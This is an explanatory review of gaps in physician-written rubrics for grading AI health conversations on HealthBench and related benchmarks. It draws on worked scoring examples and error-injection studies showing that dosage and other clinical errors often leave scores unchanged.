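# Gaps in physician-written rubrics for AI health conversations, and the errors they fail to penalize

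## How a physician's criteria become a score and a training reward

Health chatbots answer questions about symptoms, medicines and test results in free text, which is hard to grade. Researchers first tested medical language models on multiple-choice exam questions, which have an answer key, but a conversation about a sore neck has none. Several quite different replies may serve the person well, and a poor reply can go wrong in ways that nobody listed beforehand. Judgment by clinicians remains the gold standard, but Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rubrics Fail* that it is hard to scale. A second language model can give each reply an overall grade at low cost, but such models show biases unrelated to clinical correctness.

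A rubric is a list of criteria for judging the AI's answer in one conversation. Each criterion is a single statement about the answer, worth positive points if it describes something the physician wants to see and negative points if it describes something unwanted. A language model called the grader reads the answer and marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula turns the marks into a score. Developers use the score to compare models, and some also use it as the reward when they train one.

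The score depends only on the listed criteria. Coverage is the share of clinically relevant considerations and possible errors that a rubric's criteria address, and a consideration or error that no criterion addresses is a coverage gap. An error that no criterion addresses can leave the score unchanged, however dangerous it is, and is then called an unpenalized error.

### HealthBench and two related benchmarks

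The main example is HealthBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items for comparing models) that OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations. The model being tested writes the next reply in each, and a grader checks that reply against a rubric. The rubrics contain 48,562 unique criteria written by 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties. Most are conversation-specific, meaning a physician wrote them for a single conversation. Another 34 are consensus criteria, which several physicians agreed on and which recur in many conversations.

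Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *ClinConsensus* that the median HealthBench conversation has 11 criteria. In a pilot for their own benchmark of 2,500 Chinese clinical cases, they found that most cases needed between 28 and 32 criteria for adequate coverage, and they settled on 30 for every case. Eleven is low by that standard, though the comparison is loose because about 60% of their cases address health professionals, while HealthBench leans towards patients, whose questions may need fewer criteria.

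HealthBench's standard grader is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. It receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and returns a yes or a no. It does not judge whether the answer as a whole is good medicine, so a dosing error can affect the grade only if a criterion makes the dose relevant. Other researchers use different graders, so percentages from different papers are not directly comparable.

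HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI added in 2026, has 525 tasks from 190 physicians and covers work that clinicians do themselves: reasoning through a case, writing documentation and finding evidence. Farrow and colleagues count an average of 2.16 criteria per task, against 11.45 for HealthBench, which implies a little over 1,100 criteria in total. LiveMedBench uses real cases from online medical consultations and regularly adds new ones, so that they are less likely to be in models' training data. A language model generates its rubrics from reference answers. The snapshot that Farrow and colleagues used had 5,286 cases, about half in English and half in Chinese.

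### The scoring formula

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, set out the HealthBench calculation in full. Every criterion carries a number of points between −10 and 10, never zero. For one conversation the score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the number of points on criterion $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. In words: add up the points of all the criteria that the answer meets, penalties included, and divide by the total of the positive points. An answer that meets every positive criterion and triggers no penalty scores 1.

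The benchmark result is the average of these scores over all conversations, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Each conversation counts equally, regardless of how many criteria its rubric has. Only the average is clipped, so a single conversation can score below zero, and its full negative score counts toward the average.

The grader marks a negative criterion as met when the unwanted behavior is present, and the formula then subtracts the points. An answer earns no points for avoiding the behavior, which is why the denominator excludes negative points. The formula can penalize only behavior that the physician thought to write down.

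### A worked example

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, print part of a HealthBench rubric that is small enough to work through by hand. The user has a sore neck from leaning over a phone, is fairly sure that it is no emergency, and wants to know how to improve their posture. Three of the criteria are, in paraphrase:

- **+9:** the answer gives direct instructions for relieving the strain and improving posture.
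- **+6:** the answer advises less texting and more phone calls.
- **−5:** the answer fails to recommend professional help if headaches, tingling or weakness get worse, or if numbness develops.

These are selected criteria, and the full rubric may be longer. If they were the whole rubric, the positive points would total 15.

Suppose an answer explains some stretches, tells the user to hold the phone at eye level, suggests a common painkiller at its usual dose, and lists the warning signs. It meets the +9 criterion, misses the +6 because it contains nothing about texting, and avoids the −5 because it lists the warning signs. Its score is 9/15, or 0.60. Without the warning signs, it would score (9 − 5)/15, or about 0.27.

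If the painkiller dose in the answer were ten times higher and nothing else changed, the score would still be 0.60. The answer would still give direct instructions on strain and posture and list the warning signs, and none of the three criteria concerns medication.

If the answer then gains one sentence advising the user to text less and call more, it meets both positive criteria and scores 15/15, or 1.0. That is the maximum score, even though the answer still tells the user to take ten times the normal dose. The original answer, with the safe dose, scores 0.40 lower.

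The +9 criterion requires only that instructions for relieving symptoms be present, so a grader that follows the wording has no grounds for withholding the points when the instruction is an overdose. A sensible grader might still refuse to count it. But Farrow and colleagues show a pair of answers, one with a safe instruction and the other with a hundredfold dose error, to which the same grader gave indistinguishable scores under the same rubric. How often this happens across whole benchmarks would have to be measured separately.

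### Three effects of a gap

The example can be pushed a little further to separate three things that a coverage gap does.

**Good content that no criterion covers gets no credit.** Suppose the answer also asks whether the pain began after a fall or a car accident. A physician might well want to know, since an injury would change the advice. But no criterion covers the question, so asking it doesn't raise the score, and a model that habitually asks such questions scores no higher for it than one that never does.

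If the answer instead recommends an anti-inflammatory painkiller without saying that people with stomach ulcers should avoid it, it loses no points, because the rubric has no criterion for that omission. Leaving out the warning signs loses 5 points because the rubric does have a criterion for them. This difference in score need not reflect how much harm each omission could do.

**An error costs nothing.** This is the overdose.

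When a rubric lacks a criterion, it neither credits the relevant content nor penalizes its omission. If a rubric has no criterion on ulcers, an answer gets the same score whether or not it mentions them, and adding the criterion would fix both problems. Errors are harder to cover. The list of things a good answer about neck strain should contain is long but has some natural limit, whereas almost any sentence in an answer can be wrong, usually in more than one way. The dose could be ten times too high, the interval between doses too short, or the drug unsuitable for this person. To penalize each of these errors, a physician would have to think of them all before seeing the answer.

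Gaps also inflate scores by shrinking the denominator. Deleting the +6 criterion from the neck-strain rubric raises the original answer's score from 9/15 (0.60) to 9/9 (1.0), even though the answer is the same. A perfect score therefore means only that the answer met every criterion in the rubric, not that the rubric included every criterion it should have.

A flawed answer can also score well when the rubric covers its flaw. An answer that gives posture advice and suggests texting less, but omits the warning signs, triggers the penalty and still scores (15 − 5)/15, or 0.67. That beats the 0.60 of the answer that included the warning signs but left out the texting advice, because the penalty is smaller than the unrelated gain. Zheng and colleagues describe HealthBench's scoring as compensatory for this reason. Their own metric gives no credit until an answer meets 10 of its 30 criteria, then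 increasing credit as it meets more. Such a threshold changes how the listed criteria combine, but an overdose that none of the 30 criteria covers would still go unpenalized.

### From score to reward

Researchers first used rubrics to test finished models, but soon began using them to train new ones. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding its better outputs, and it works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether the answer is right. Health advice has no such check, so a rubric score can be used in its place.

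Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The trained model scored 23.9% when its reward was another model's overall rating, given without a rubric, and 34.8% when the rating model was given the physicians' rubrics. This large gain helps explain the method's appeal. But the test also used HealthBench rubrics, so the gain doesn't show whether the model improved or got worse on matters those rubrics leave out.

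The language model in training is called the policy. Each round of training goes roughly as follows:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt. They differ because the policy picks each word partly at random. Gunjal and colleagues sample 16 answers per prompt.
2. A grader checks each answer against the rubric for that prompt, and the resulting score becomes the answer's reward.
3. The training software averages the rewards in the group and compares each answer with that average.
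4. It then adjusts the policy's parameters so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

This procedure, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers in its group. An answer with a reward of 0.60 becomes more likely if the others average 0.40, but less likely if they average 0.80.

Suppose that the policy has written four answers to the neck-strain question, and that the reward is the HealthBench formula without the clipping, as Wang and colleagues use it:

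| Sampled answer | Criteria met | Reward | Difference from group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posture advice, safe dose, no warning signs | +9, −5 | 0.27 | −0.35 |
| Posture advice, safe dose, warning signs | +9 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| Posture advice, tenfold overdose, warning signs | +9 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| Posture advice, tenfold overdose, warning signs, advice to text less | +9, +6 | 1.00 | +0.38 |

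The average is about 0.62. (GRPO normally also divides each reward's difference from the average by the spread of the rewards in the group, which changes the size of the adjustment but not its direction.) The update makes the last answer more likely and the first one much less likely. The two middle answers get the same very small adjustment, although one is safe and the other gives an overdose.

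The last row is more troubling because the reward is a single number for the whole answer and, as Wang and colleagues note, does not identify which of the policy's decisions earned it. The sentence about texting earned the extra points, but the update raises the probability of everything in that answer, including the dose. In another group, the highest-scoring answer might contain the safe dose, and the update would then favor that dose. The reward contains no information about doses, so what the policy learns to do about them depends on what else is in the answers where they appear.

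The simplest case is a group of two answers that are identical except for the dose, which the rubric does not cover. Both score 0.60, so neither differs from the group average and the policy learns nothing from comparing them. The same is true of any two answers that differ only in something the rubric omits, apart from accidental differences in the grader's marks. Training does not directly push the policy from the worse answer towards the better one, and more rounds with the same rubric do not change this.

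Details of the formula vary between training methods. One version that Gunjal and colleagues tested rewords every penalty as something to achieve and divides the points earned by the total available. In the worked example, the −5 would become a +5 for recommending professional help when symptoms get worse, and the first answer would score 14/20, or 0.70, whether or not it contained the overdose. Computing a reward as a weighted sum of separate verdicts on each criterion is called additive aggregation, and the argument about the two answers applies to every reward computed this way.

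It applies less strictly to another version from the same paper, the one behind the 34.8%, in which the grader reads the whole rubric and then gives the answer one overall rating from 1 to 10. This grader can lower the rating for an overdose that no criterion covers, but it has to detect the overdose without help from the rubric.

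## Why one physician's list leaves things out

The physicians who wrote HealthBench's rubrics come from many countries and specialties, but the one who writes the criteria for a given conversation has one specialty and knows one country's practice best. For the sore neck, a rheumatologist might think of inflammatory disease, an emergency physician of a fall or a car crash, and a family doctor of the other medicines the person takes. Each could write a sensible rubric that leaves out what the other two would have put first.

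Physicians also have limited time. *Health-SCORE* (2026), a paper on cheaper rubrics for training health models, reports that the 262 physicians worked on HealthBench for 11 months. That averages about 19 conversations and 185 criteria per physician, though it doesn't show how many hours one rubric took. Physicians also have a reason to limit the number of criteria. When Zheng and colleagues piloted their Chinese benchmark, they found that rubrics with too few criteria missed the core of a case, but rubrics with too many spread the evaluation across minor details. Each physician has to judge when to stop adding criteria, and their judgments will differ.

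The physician also has to write the list before the answers exist, since developers run HealthBench on models released after it. A physician can foresee that a chatbot may leave out the warning signs, but it is harder to foresee a misplaced decimal point in the dose in an otherwise excellent answer.

Some rubric designers deliberately keep the clinicians who write criteria from seeing model answers. Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning*, had clinicians derive 184 criteria for five difficult tasks from ideal answers written by clinicians, and they count this as a guarantee of validity. The approach has some merit, because clinicians who have read a few models' answers may write criteria that fit only those models. But without seeing any model answers, they have to guess which errors models will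 make.

The last cause, the endless variety of possible errors, would remain even if physicians had unlimited time. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a lung cancer benchmark, gives errors unusual attention. Its software generates criteria from a clinical guideline, and the average question has about 12 criteria for content that should be present and 7 for errors. The worst errors fail the whole answer. Seven is more than three times the total number of criteria in an average HealthBench Professional rubric, but an error that none of the seven covers would still go unpenalized. HealthBench's rubrics also favour required content over errors, an imbalance that researchers have since measured.

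### Whether a second physician checked

A second physician could fix some of these omissions, but the published descriptions do not make clear whether one reviewed the conversation-specific criteria. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench, describes the 34 consensus criteria as validated by multiple physicians but does not mention a second check of the conversation-specific ones. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, describe the criteria of HealthBench Professional as "written and vetted by physicians" but do not say whether anyone other than a criterion's author vetted it.

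*JHealthBench-L* (2026) provides some indirect evidence of what a second reading finds. Physicians reviewed HealthBench criteria adapted for Japan and flagged 67 items. About a third of the problems came from the original criteria, including duplicates, contradictions and unfinished text. In one rubric, a 50-year-old with no family history of cancer asked which screenings to have. Two criteria worth 7 points each rewarded listing screenings for other conditions and giving general lifestyle advice, while four others penalized straying from the question. In a rubric on leg cramps, the reviewers doubted the evidence for taking 7 points off an answer that recommends cold. These flags don't give an error rate for HealthBench, but they show that such defects got past whatever checking took place.

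Other benchmarks document a second check. In Zheng and colleagues' ClinConsensus, a physician other than the author reviewed every case, and senior clinicians audited about a fifth of the cases that remained after screening. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) divides the work among 14 clinicians: two set the scope, seven write the criteria, three verify the evidence and two settle disputes. Each criterion names one expected or prohibited behavior, and each medical claim has a source.

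Reviewers who start from a finished list are good at catching criteria that are wrong, vague or unsupported. They are probably worse at noticing missing ones, because they mostly judge what is on the list instead of writing a second list without seeing the first.

### What more authors would add

Suppose, for illustration, that a physician lists each relevant consideration with probability 0.6. One physician then leaves out 40% of them on average. If a second physician works independently, the combined list omits a consideration only when both miss it, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. With three independent physicians, the share falls to 6.4%. In general, $n$ independent physicians who each list a consideration with probability $p$ leave out an average share of $(1-p)^n$.

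Real authors are not independent, because some considerations occur to nearly every physician and others to hardly any. Suppose instead that half the considerations are obvious, so that each author lists them with probability 0.9, and that the other half are obscure, with a probability of 0.3. The average is still 0.6 and one author still misses 40%, but additional authors now help much less. All the figures in this table are illustrative:

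| Number of authors | Unlisted, if authors are independent | Unlisted, if authors share blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 17.2% |

Almost everything that two or three authors still miss in the last column belongs to the obscure half.

Physicians who write rubrics for the same benchmark are likely to share blind spots, because they learn from overlapping textbooks and guidelines, usually work from the same instructions, and all see health conversations as physicians. *Beyond the Rubric* (2025), which applied HealthBench to Myna Bolo, an Indian chatbot for sexual and reproductive health, found that the rubrics lacked a patient's perspective. The study's work with communities had repeatedly shown that people, especially those with limited literacy, want brief next steps and warning signs rather than detailed guidelines. A second physician might also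 overlook this preference. A second author has more to add where physicians disagree, as they do even over HealthBench's consensus criteria.

The calculation covers only considerations that somebody could list in advance, so it does not extend to errors.

### An audit against guidelines

A physician's list can be checked against clinical guidelines, which set out the care that medical bodies recommend. *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026), which argues that medical AI neglects data on what happened to real patients after treatment, reports such a check. A language model labeled the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, with some manual checks. It classed 881 (78%) as grounded in a guideline, 67 (6%) as absent from the guideline, 28 (2%) as contradicted by it, and 150 (13%) as not clinical. It labeled the remaining nine "absence of evidence". Of the clinical criteria, about 89% were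 grounded in a guideline.

That result is reassuring about the criteria physicians wrote. There are only 28 contradictions, though they matter because an answer that follows the guideline may lose credit for it.

The audit cannot show what a rubric is missing, because it only checks whether each criterion appears in a guideline. If a guideline makes ten recommendations that bear on a conversation, and the rubric has two criteria, each matching a different one, the audit would find 100% of the criteria grounded even though the rubric covers only a fifth of the recommendations. A coverage test would instead check whether each recommendation has a matching criterion. HealthBench Professional has only about two criteria per task, so it could do well on the audit and badly on a coverage test.

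Kaul and Khurshid regard guidelines as fairly coarse summaries that can hide uncertainty and differences between patients, so they would not treat them as conclusive. A grounded criterion agrees with a document, which is some evidence, but not proof, that following the criterion helps people.

### One country's practice

Guidelines also differ between countries, and so do drug approvals, emergency numbers and the usual route to a specialist. Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, examined how well HealthBench fits Japan. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort all 5,000 conversations and their rubrics by whether they would apply there:

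| Label | Conversations | Rubric labels |
|---|---|---|
| Directly applicable | 4,106 (82.1%) | 1,956 (39.1%) |
| Applicable with adjustments | 716 (14.3%) | 2,855 (57.1%) |
| Inapplicable | 133 (2.7%) | 189 (3.8%) |

Patients in Japan ask much the same questions, but the standard for a good answer often has to change. Hisada and colleagues use the word "criteria" for the second column, but its labels add up to 5,000, the number of conversations, while HealthBench has 48,562 criteria. The model therefore seems to have given one label to each whole rubric. If one of a rubric's 11 criteria mentions an American telephone line, the whole rubric needs adjusting, so the 39.1% does not mean that most individual criteria fail in Japan.

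The same researchers machine-translated the conversations and had GPT-4.1 answer in Japanese. It scored 0.446, compared with 0.479 on the original benchmark, and the gap was widest in the global health category (0.338 compared with 0.398). They attribute much of the drop to a grader that applied English criteria too literally to Japanese answers, so the drop is a poor measure of differences in medical practice.

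A criterion written for another country can be wrong for local users and also leave a gap in the rubric. If a rubric awards points for an American crisis line, an answer with the right Japanese number may miss those points, and a wrong Japanese number may go unpenalized. The Indian study similarly found that HealthBench sometimes gave low scores to answers that local clinicians would consider safe and practical.

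In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) object more generally that HealthBench relies on expert opinion rather than on stronger clinical evidence, and so risks writing regional biases and individual clinicians' idiosyncrasies into the standard. Evidence-based medicine ranks one expert's opinion well below a guideline built on trials, but a rubric awards points according to its author's opinion. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that the Kenyan team also objected to the neglect of tropical diseases and to Western clinical assumptions. The team proposed criteria based on Kenyan, South African and World Health Organization guidelines, but did not run an evaluation.

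The objection is therefore an argument about a risk whose size has not been measured. The guideline audit weakens one part of it, because few criteria in HealthBench Professional contradict the guidelines, although that is a different benchmark. The audit cannot test the complaint about tropical diseases, because when rubrics omit a disease, there is no criterion to check.

### Longer lists and shorter ones

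Requiring physicians to write longer lists may do more to ensure that they all cover common considerations than to draw out unusual ones. ClinConsensus requires 30 criteria per case, but only about 42% of them, or 12 to 13 per case, are unique to one case, and the rest recur in others. That number is close to the length of a typical HealthBench rubric, though the comparison is rough because HealthBench rubrics can also include consensus criteria. Zheng and colleagues also leave explicit penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

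To set its scoring threshold, the team had physicians answer 285 of the cases, and an independent group of physicians graded the answers. On average the answers met 10.19 of the 30 criteria, which the team rounded to 10. Physicians leave out much of what they know when they write an answer, and most of the physicians in the pool were residents. The team had also excluded cases on which models met more than half the criteria, so the remaining rubrics were demanding. For these reasons, the average doesn't show that one physician covers only a third of what matters. Still, the answers included surprisingly little of what other physicians thought to require.

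The number of criteria needed depends on the task. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) report that Ismail and colleagues' five tasks had between 25 and 62 criteria each. Jiang and colleagues recommend scoring completeness separately from correctness. That seems sensible here, since a longer list of required content can measure completeness much better and still miss a wrong dose.

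The rubrics in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) were much shorter, with 1 to 15 criteria and a median of 5. The study used 823 clinical encounters to evaluate Hyperscribe, a program that turns recorded consultations into chart entries. For each encounter, two clinicians separately compared three to five of the program's notes, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric. Every rubric was meant to include two standard criteria, on completeness and on not repeating what the chart already contained, so a typical clinician added only about three more.

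Shah and colleagues then tested each rubric. A rubric passed if the preferred note's lowest score over three grading runs exceeded the rejected note's highest score. Clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 passed, and the study used 1,646. A few criteria can evidently reproduce a clinician's choice between two notes the clinician has already read. The test does not show whether the same criteria would catch a different fault in a third note. Every criterion begins with "Reward for" and carries positive points, so an error lowers the score only if it makes the note fail one of the listed requirements.

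Two clinicians wrote rubrics for the same encounter, so the study also gives some idea of how far clinicians agree. The researchers ranked ten notes per encounter by each clinician's rubric and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. For the later versions of the program, tau was between 0.38 and 0.43. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.4 means that the two rubrics put about 70% of the pairs of notes in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Part of the disagreement is because nearly all the later notes scored close to the maximum, so small differences decided the order. Different weights on the same criteria could explain more of it. But the rankings would probably agree more closely if each clinician had captured most of what mattered.

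### Reliable but rigid

In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared human-written rubrics with ones generated by language models. They used 85 rubrics and 255 expert annotations to catalogue eight ways a rubric can fail. None of their five sources was clinical, so the results apply to medicine only by analogy.

Human-written rubrics were more reliable, meaning that different graders should be more likely to give the same answer the same score. Of these rubrics, 53% used words such as "clear" or "appropriate" without defining them, compared with 87% of the generated ones. But 63% of the human-written rubrics were misaligned or rigid, meaning they graded the wrong thing or demanded something narrower than the prompt asked for, compared with 20% of the generated ones. And 47% had no criterion for some requirement of the prompt, compared with 37%. These percentages would fit a sample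 of only 19 human-written and 30 generated rubrics. If that was the sample, the difference in missing criteria amounts to about two rubrics, while the difference in misaligned or rigid rubrics is much harder to attribute to chance.

A physician who writes a rubric with one good answer in mind may turn that answer's details into requirements and forget the alternatives, making the rubric both too rigid and incomplete. This seems to have happened in the neck-strain rubric, which gives 6 points for advising more phone calls and less texting. An answer that suggests a phone stand might help as much but would not earn those points.

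Dixit and Hosseini used five language models to check HealthBench Professional for the failures listed in the RIFT catalogue. By majority vote, the models judged 55.9% of the criteria misaligned or rigid and found that 89.1% of the conversations lacked a criterion for something the prompt called for. The first figure is compatible with the guideline audit because a criterion can be medically correct and still require more than the user asked for.

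Dixit and Hosseini also found that a consideration can be on the list without affecting the score. Some criteria award full points for meeting "at least one of the following". In 52 of the 219 such criteria that they could break into parts, the answer satisfied exactly one option and received full points, so the other options made no difference. When they split these criteria into separately scored parts, scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points. Splitting all the bundled criteria did not change the ranking of the six models they compared, and they acknowledge that "at least one" may be exactly what the physician meant.

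The 89.1% figure is the closest thing so far to a measurement of missing criteria, but it is uncertain. The five models agreed only slightly better than chance on which items had a given defect, and no clinicians confirmed their labels. When Qi and colleagues compared two similar detectors with human experts on missing criteria, one matched the experts moderately well and the other rather poorly. The figure also counts a conversation with one missing criterion the same as a conversation with ten. It covers only requirements that the prompt implies, so a rubric could pass as complete even if none of its criteria would catch a tenfold overdose.

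## How often a factual error leaves the score unchanged

Error injection means putting an error into an answer and scoring it again. It tests how often a gap in the rubric changes the result, which looking for missing criteria doesn't show. Farrow and colleagues ran this test on 6,344 pairs of answers from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench.

### How they inserted the errors

For each conversation, the procedure had six steps:

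1. o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, wrote an answer. On the sampled HealthBench conversations its answers averaged 0.61.
2. Two other models judged which of 13 error types the answer could carry. A dosage error, for instance, needs an answer that discusses medication. A type went forward only if both models agreed.
3. Another model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, inserted one error of that type and left the rest of the answer alone. It did not see the rubric, so it could not aim for the criteria or steer around them.
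4. A program compared the two versions and rejected edits that went beyond set limits. A dosage error could change no more than about six tokens (words or pieces of words).
5. A checking model confirmed that the answer contained exactly one new error of the right type, that the error could plausibly affect diagnosis or management, and that the text still read fluently. A rejected edit got one more attempt before the researchers discarded it.
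6. The benchmark's usual grader scored both versions separately against the same rubric, one criterion at a time. This was GPT-4.1 for HealthBench and LiveMedBench, and the newer GPT-5.4 for HealthBench Professional.

Under the instructions for dosage errors, the model had to compare every dose and schedule in the answer and change the one that carried the most risk. One example lowers the steroid dose for an asthma flare from 40 mg a day to 5 mg, which is too little to work. If the answer gave the same value twice, the model had to change it in both places, because a contradiction would reveal the error.

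Some types of error add or remove text instead of replacing it. The model fabricated evidence by attaching an invented study, statistic or guideline to a claim, and left nearly all the existing wording intact. It created omissions by deleting a management step or a warning.

### Whether the errors matter to clinicians

A tie is worrying only if the error matters, and the checking model had strict instructions to reject errors that don't. One example in the instructions was a blood pressure target raised from 130/80 to 135/85 in a patient whose urgent problem was high potassium. The model was to reject this error because nobody would treat the patient differently.

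Farrow and colleagues also had 12 reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two senior physiotherapists and a clinical pharmacist) assess 117 HealthBench pairs, nine for each error type. Two reviewers independently saw each pair with the altered text highlighted, and answered whether the change could affect the patient's diagnosis or management. They answered yes in 80.3% of the 234 reviews, including every review of dosage errors, threshold errors and under-triage (advising someone to wait when they need medical attention).

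One pair concerned a child's ear infection. The original answer suggested "pain/fever medicine (like acetaminophen or ibuprofen)", and the altered version suggested aspirin instead. In children, aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness. A medical student and a physiotherapist reviewed the pair, and both said the change could affect the child's care. The student added that a parent might conclude from the wording that aspirin is safe for children.

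The reviewers agreed less about errors that make a claim sound stronger without contradicting it. In an answer about hair transplants, the model attached an invented registry of 15,000 cases to a correct survival figure. A doctor thought the invented registry might persuade a patient to consent. A physiotherapist called the fabrication unethical but thought it would not change the patient's management. Reviewers gave the same verdict on only two of the nine pairs with fabricated evidence, compared with 69.2% of pairs overall.

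Four types of error accounted for much of the disagreement: fabricated evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses and over-triage (urging immediate care when it isn't needed). For the other nine types, reviewers answered yes in 87.0% of reviews. All 117 pairs contained an error that had passed the earlier checks, so the review doesn't show how often the same reviewers would have answered yes for a harmless edit.

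### Results on the three benchmarks

The most common outcome on every benchmark was a tie:

| Benchmark | Conversations | Pairs | Original scored higher | Tied | Original scored lower | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 458 | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 512 | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 452 | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

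Most conversations supplied several pairs with different errors. The percentages give each conversation equal weight, however many pairs it supplied.

The answer with an inserted error scored the same as or better than the original in about 69% of pairs on HealthBench, 84% on LiveMedBench and 93% on HealthBench Professional.

The last column is the paired AUROC, the share of pairs in which the better answer scores higher, with ties counted as half. If $W$, $T$ and $L$ are the shares of pairs in which the original scored higher, the same and lower, then for HealthBench

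$$\text{AUROC} = W + \tfrac{1}{2}T = 0.311 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.577) \approx 0.599$$

Chance is 0.5 and a perfect result is 1. It would be a mistake to read 0.599 as meaning that the rubrics penalize 60% of errors, because almost half of that number comes from ties. Since the three shares add up to 1, the same formula can also be written as

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(W - L)$$

The value therefore depends only on the difference between how often the original scores higher and how often it scores lower. A rubric gets 0.5 if every pair ties, or if the original scores higher in half the pairs and lower in the other half. HealthBench Professional is close to the first case.

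A pair counts as a success if the altered answer loses any points, so none of these figures measures the size of the penalty. An answer with an error that could kill someone may have lost only one point out of fifty.

### Which errors lower the score

The HealthBench average combines error types with very different results:

| Error type | Reviews saying care could change | Answers with no relevant criterion | Original scored higher | Paired AUROC |
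|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage: advises waiting when the person needs medical attention | 100% | 24% | 72.8% | 0.846 |
| Treatment error: recommends something the evidence contradicts | 94% | 45% | 60.5% | 0.774 |
| Missed contraindication: the treatment is unsafe for this patient | 94% | 47% | 56.7% | 0.761 |
| Over-triage: urges immediate care without need | 72% | 47% | 46.6% | 0.675 |
| Omission: leaves out a critical step or warning | 94% | 35% | 33.6% | 0.615 |
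| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 41% | 31.3% | 0.593 |
| Overgeneralization: extends a finding to a wider group | 67% | 64% | 20.3% | 0.552 |
| Dosage error: right drug, wrong amount or schedule | 100% | 72% | 19.9% | 0.541 |
| Overconfidence: states an uncertain outcome as certain | 67% | 79% | 17.8% | 0.541 |
| Additional diagnosis: adds one that needs further tests | 72% | 80% | 19.0% | 0.524 |
| Threshold error: right action, wrong cut-off or target | 100% | 88% | 15.8% | 0.518 |
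| Fabricated evidence | 50% | 95% | 18.8% | 0.516 |

The table omits the thirteenth type, failure to ask for needed information, because it had only six HealthBench pairs.

The column on relevant criteria explains much of the pattern. A majority vote of three language models determined whether each conversation-specific criterion concerned the content that the error had changed. Of the altered answers examined, 66% had no relevant criterion. This share ranged from 24% for under-triage to 95% for fabricated evidence.

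A physician who reads a conversation about chest pain will probably write a criterion on seeking emergency care, and a response that under-triages the patient will fail it. Threshold errors are harder to foresee because the criterion has to state the number, such as the potassium level at which a patient needs same-day assessment. Fabricated evidence is harder still to foresee because the physician can't know in advance which study a response will invent.

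Even a criterion relevant to the error often didn't distinguish the original answer from the altered one. When Farrow and colleagues calculated the paired AUROC for single criteria instead of whole rubrics, it was only 0.609 for relevant criteria and 0.508 for unrelated ones. An AUROC of 0.609 means that the original answer met a relevant criterion and the altered answer failed it only about 22 percentage points more often than the reverse.

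The definition of "relevant" may partly explain this. A criterion counted as relevant to a dosage error if it referred to the drug. A criterion that rewards recommending acetaminophen would count, even though an answer that recommends ten times the normal dose would still meet it. The 72% in the table may therefore understate how often a rubric had no criterion that an answer could fail for giving the wrong dose.

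Dosage and threshold errors have some of the lowest AUROCs, although every reviewer thought they could change care. Fabricated evidence has the lowest AUROC and also the lowest share of yes votes, which gives some support to the idea that the unpenalized errors are mostly ones clinicians found harmless. But across the nine types on which reviewers mostly agreed, the pooled AUROC, weighted by number of pairs, is still only about 0.62, and the original scored higher in about 34% of those pairs. Leaving out the disputed types therefore barely changes the result.

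Error types ranked in much the same order on LiveMedBench, though its rubrics separated the pairs less well. The figure for under-triage, for example, dropped to 0.680 there and to 0.531 on HealthBench Professional. Missed contraindications, treatment errors and omissions were the only types clearly above chance on all three benchmarks.

Dosage errors on HealthBench Professional gave an AUROC of 0.500. The responses with the right and wrong dose tied in 92.7% of pairs, and in the rest the wrong dose scored higher as often as the right one. These tasks are clinicians' own work, so a wrong dose could end up in a prescription or a patient's notes.

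### Why some erroneous answers score higher

In 11.2% of HealthBench pairs, the answer with the error scored higher than the original. Most of these reversals are probably due to inconsistent grading. The grader marks each answer separately and sometimes gives different marks to the same wording.

Farrow and colleagues graded all 1,921 HealthBench pairs again on another day, with the same grader and settings. The overall percentages hardly changed, but 252 pairs (13%) switched categories (higher, tied or lower). Ties are especially likely to change because they nearly always require the grader to give both versions the same mark on every criterion.

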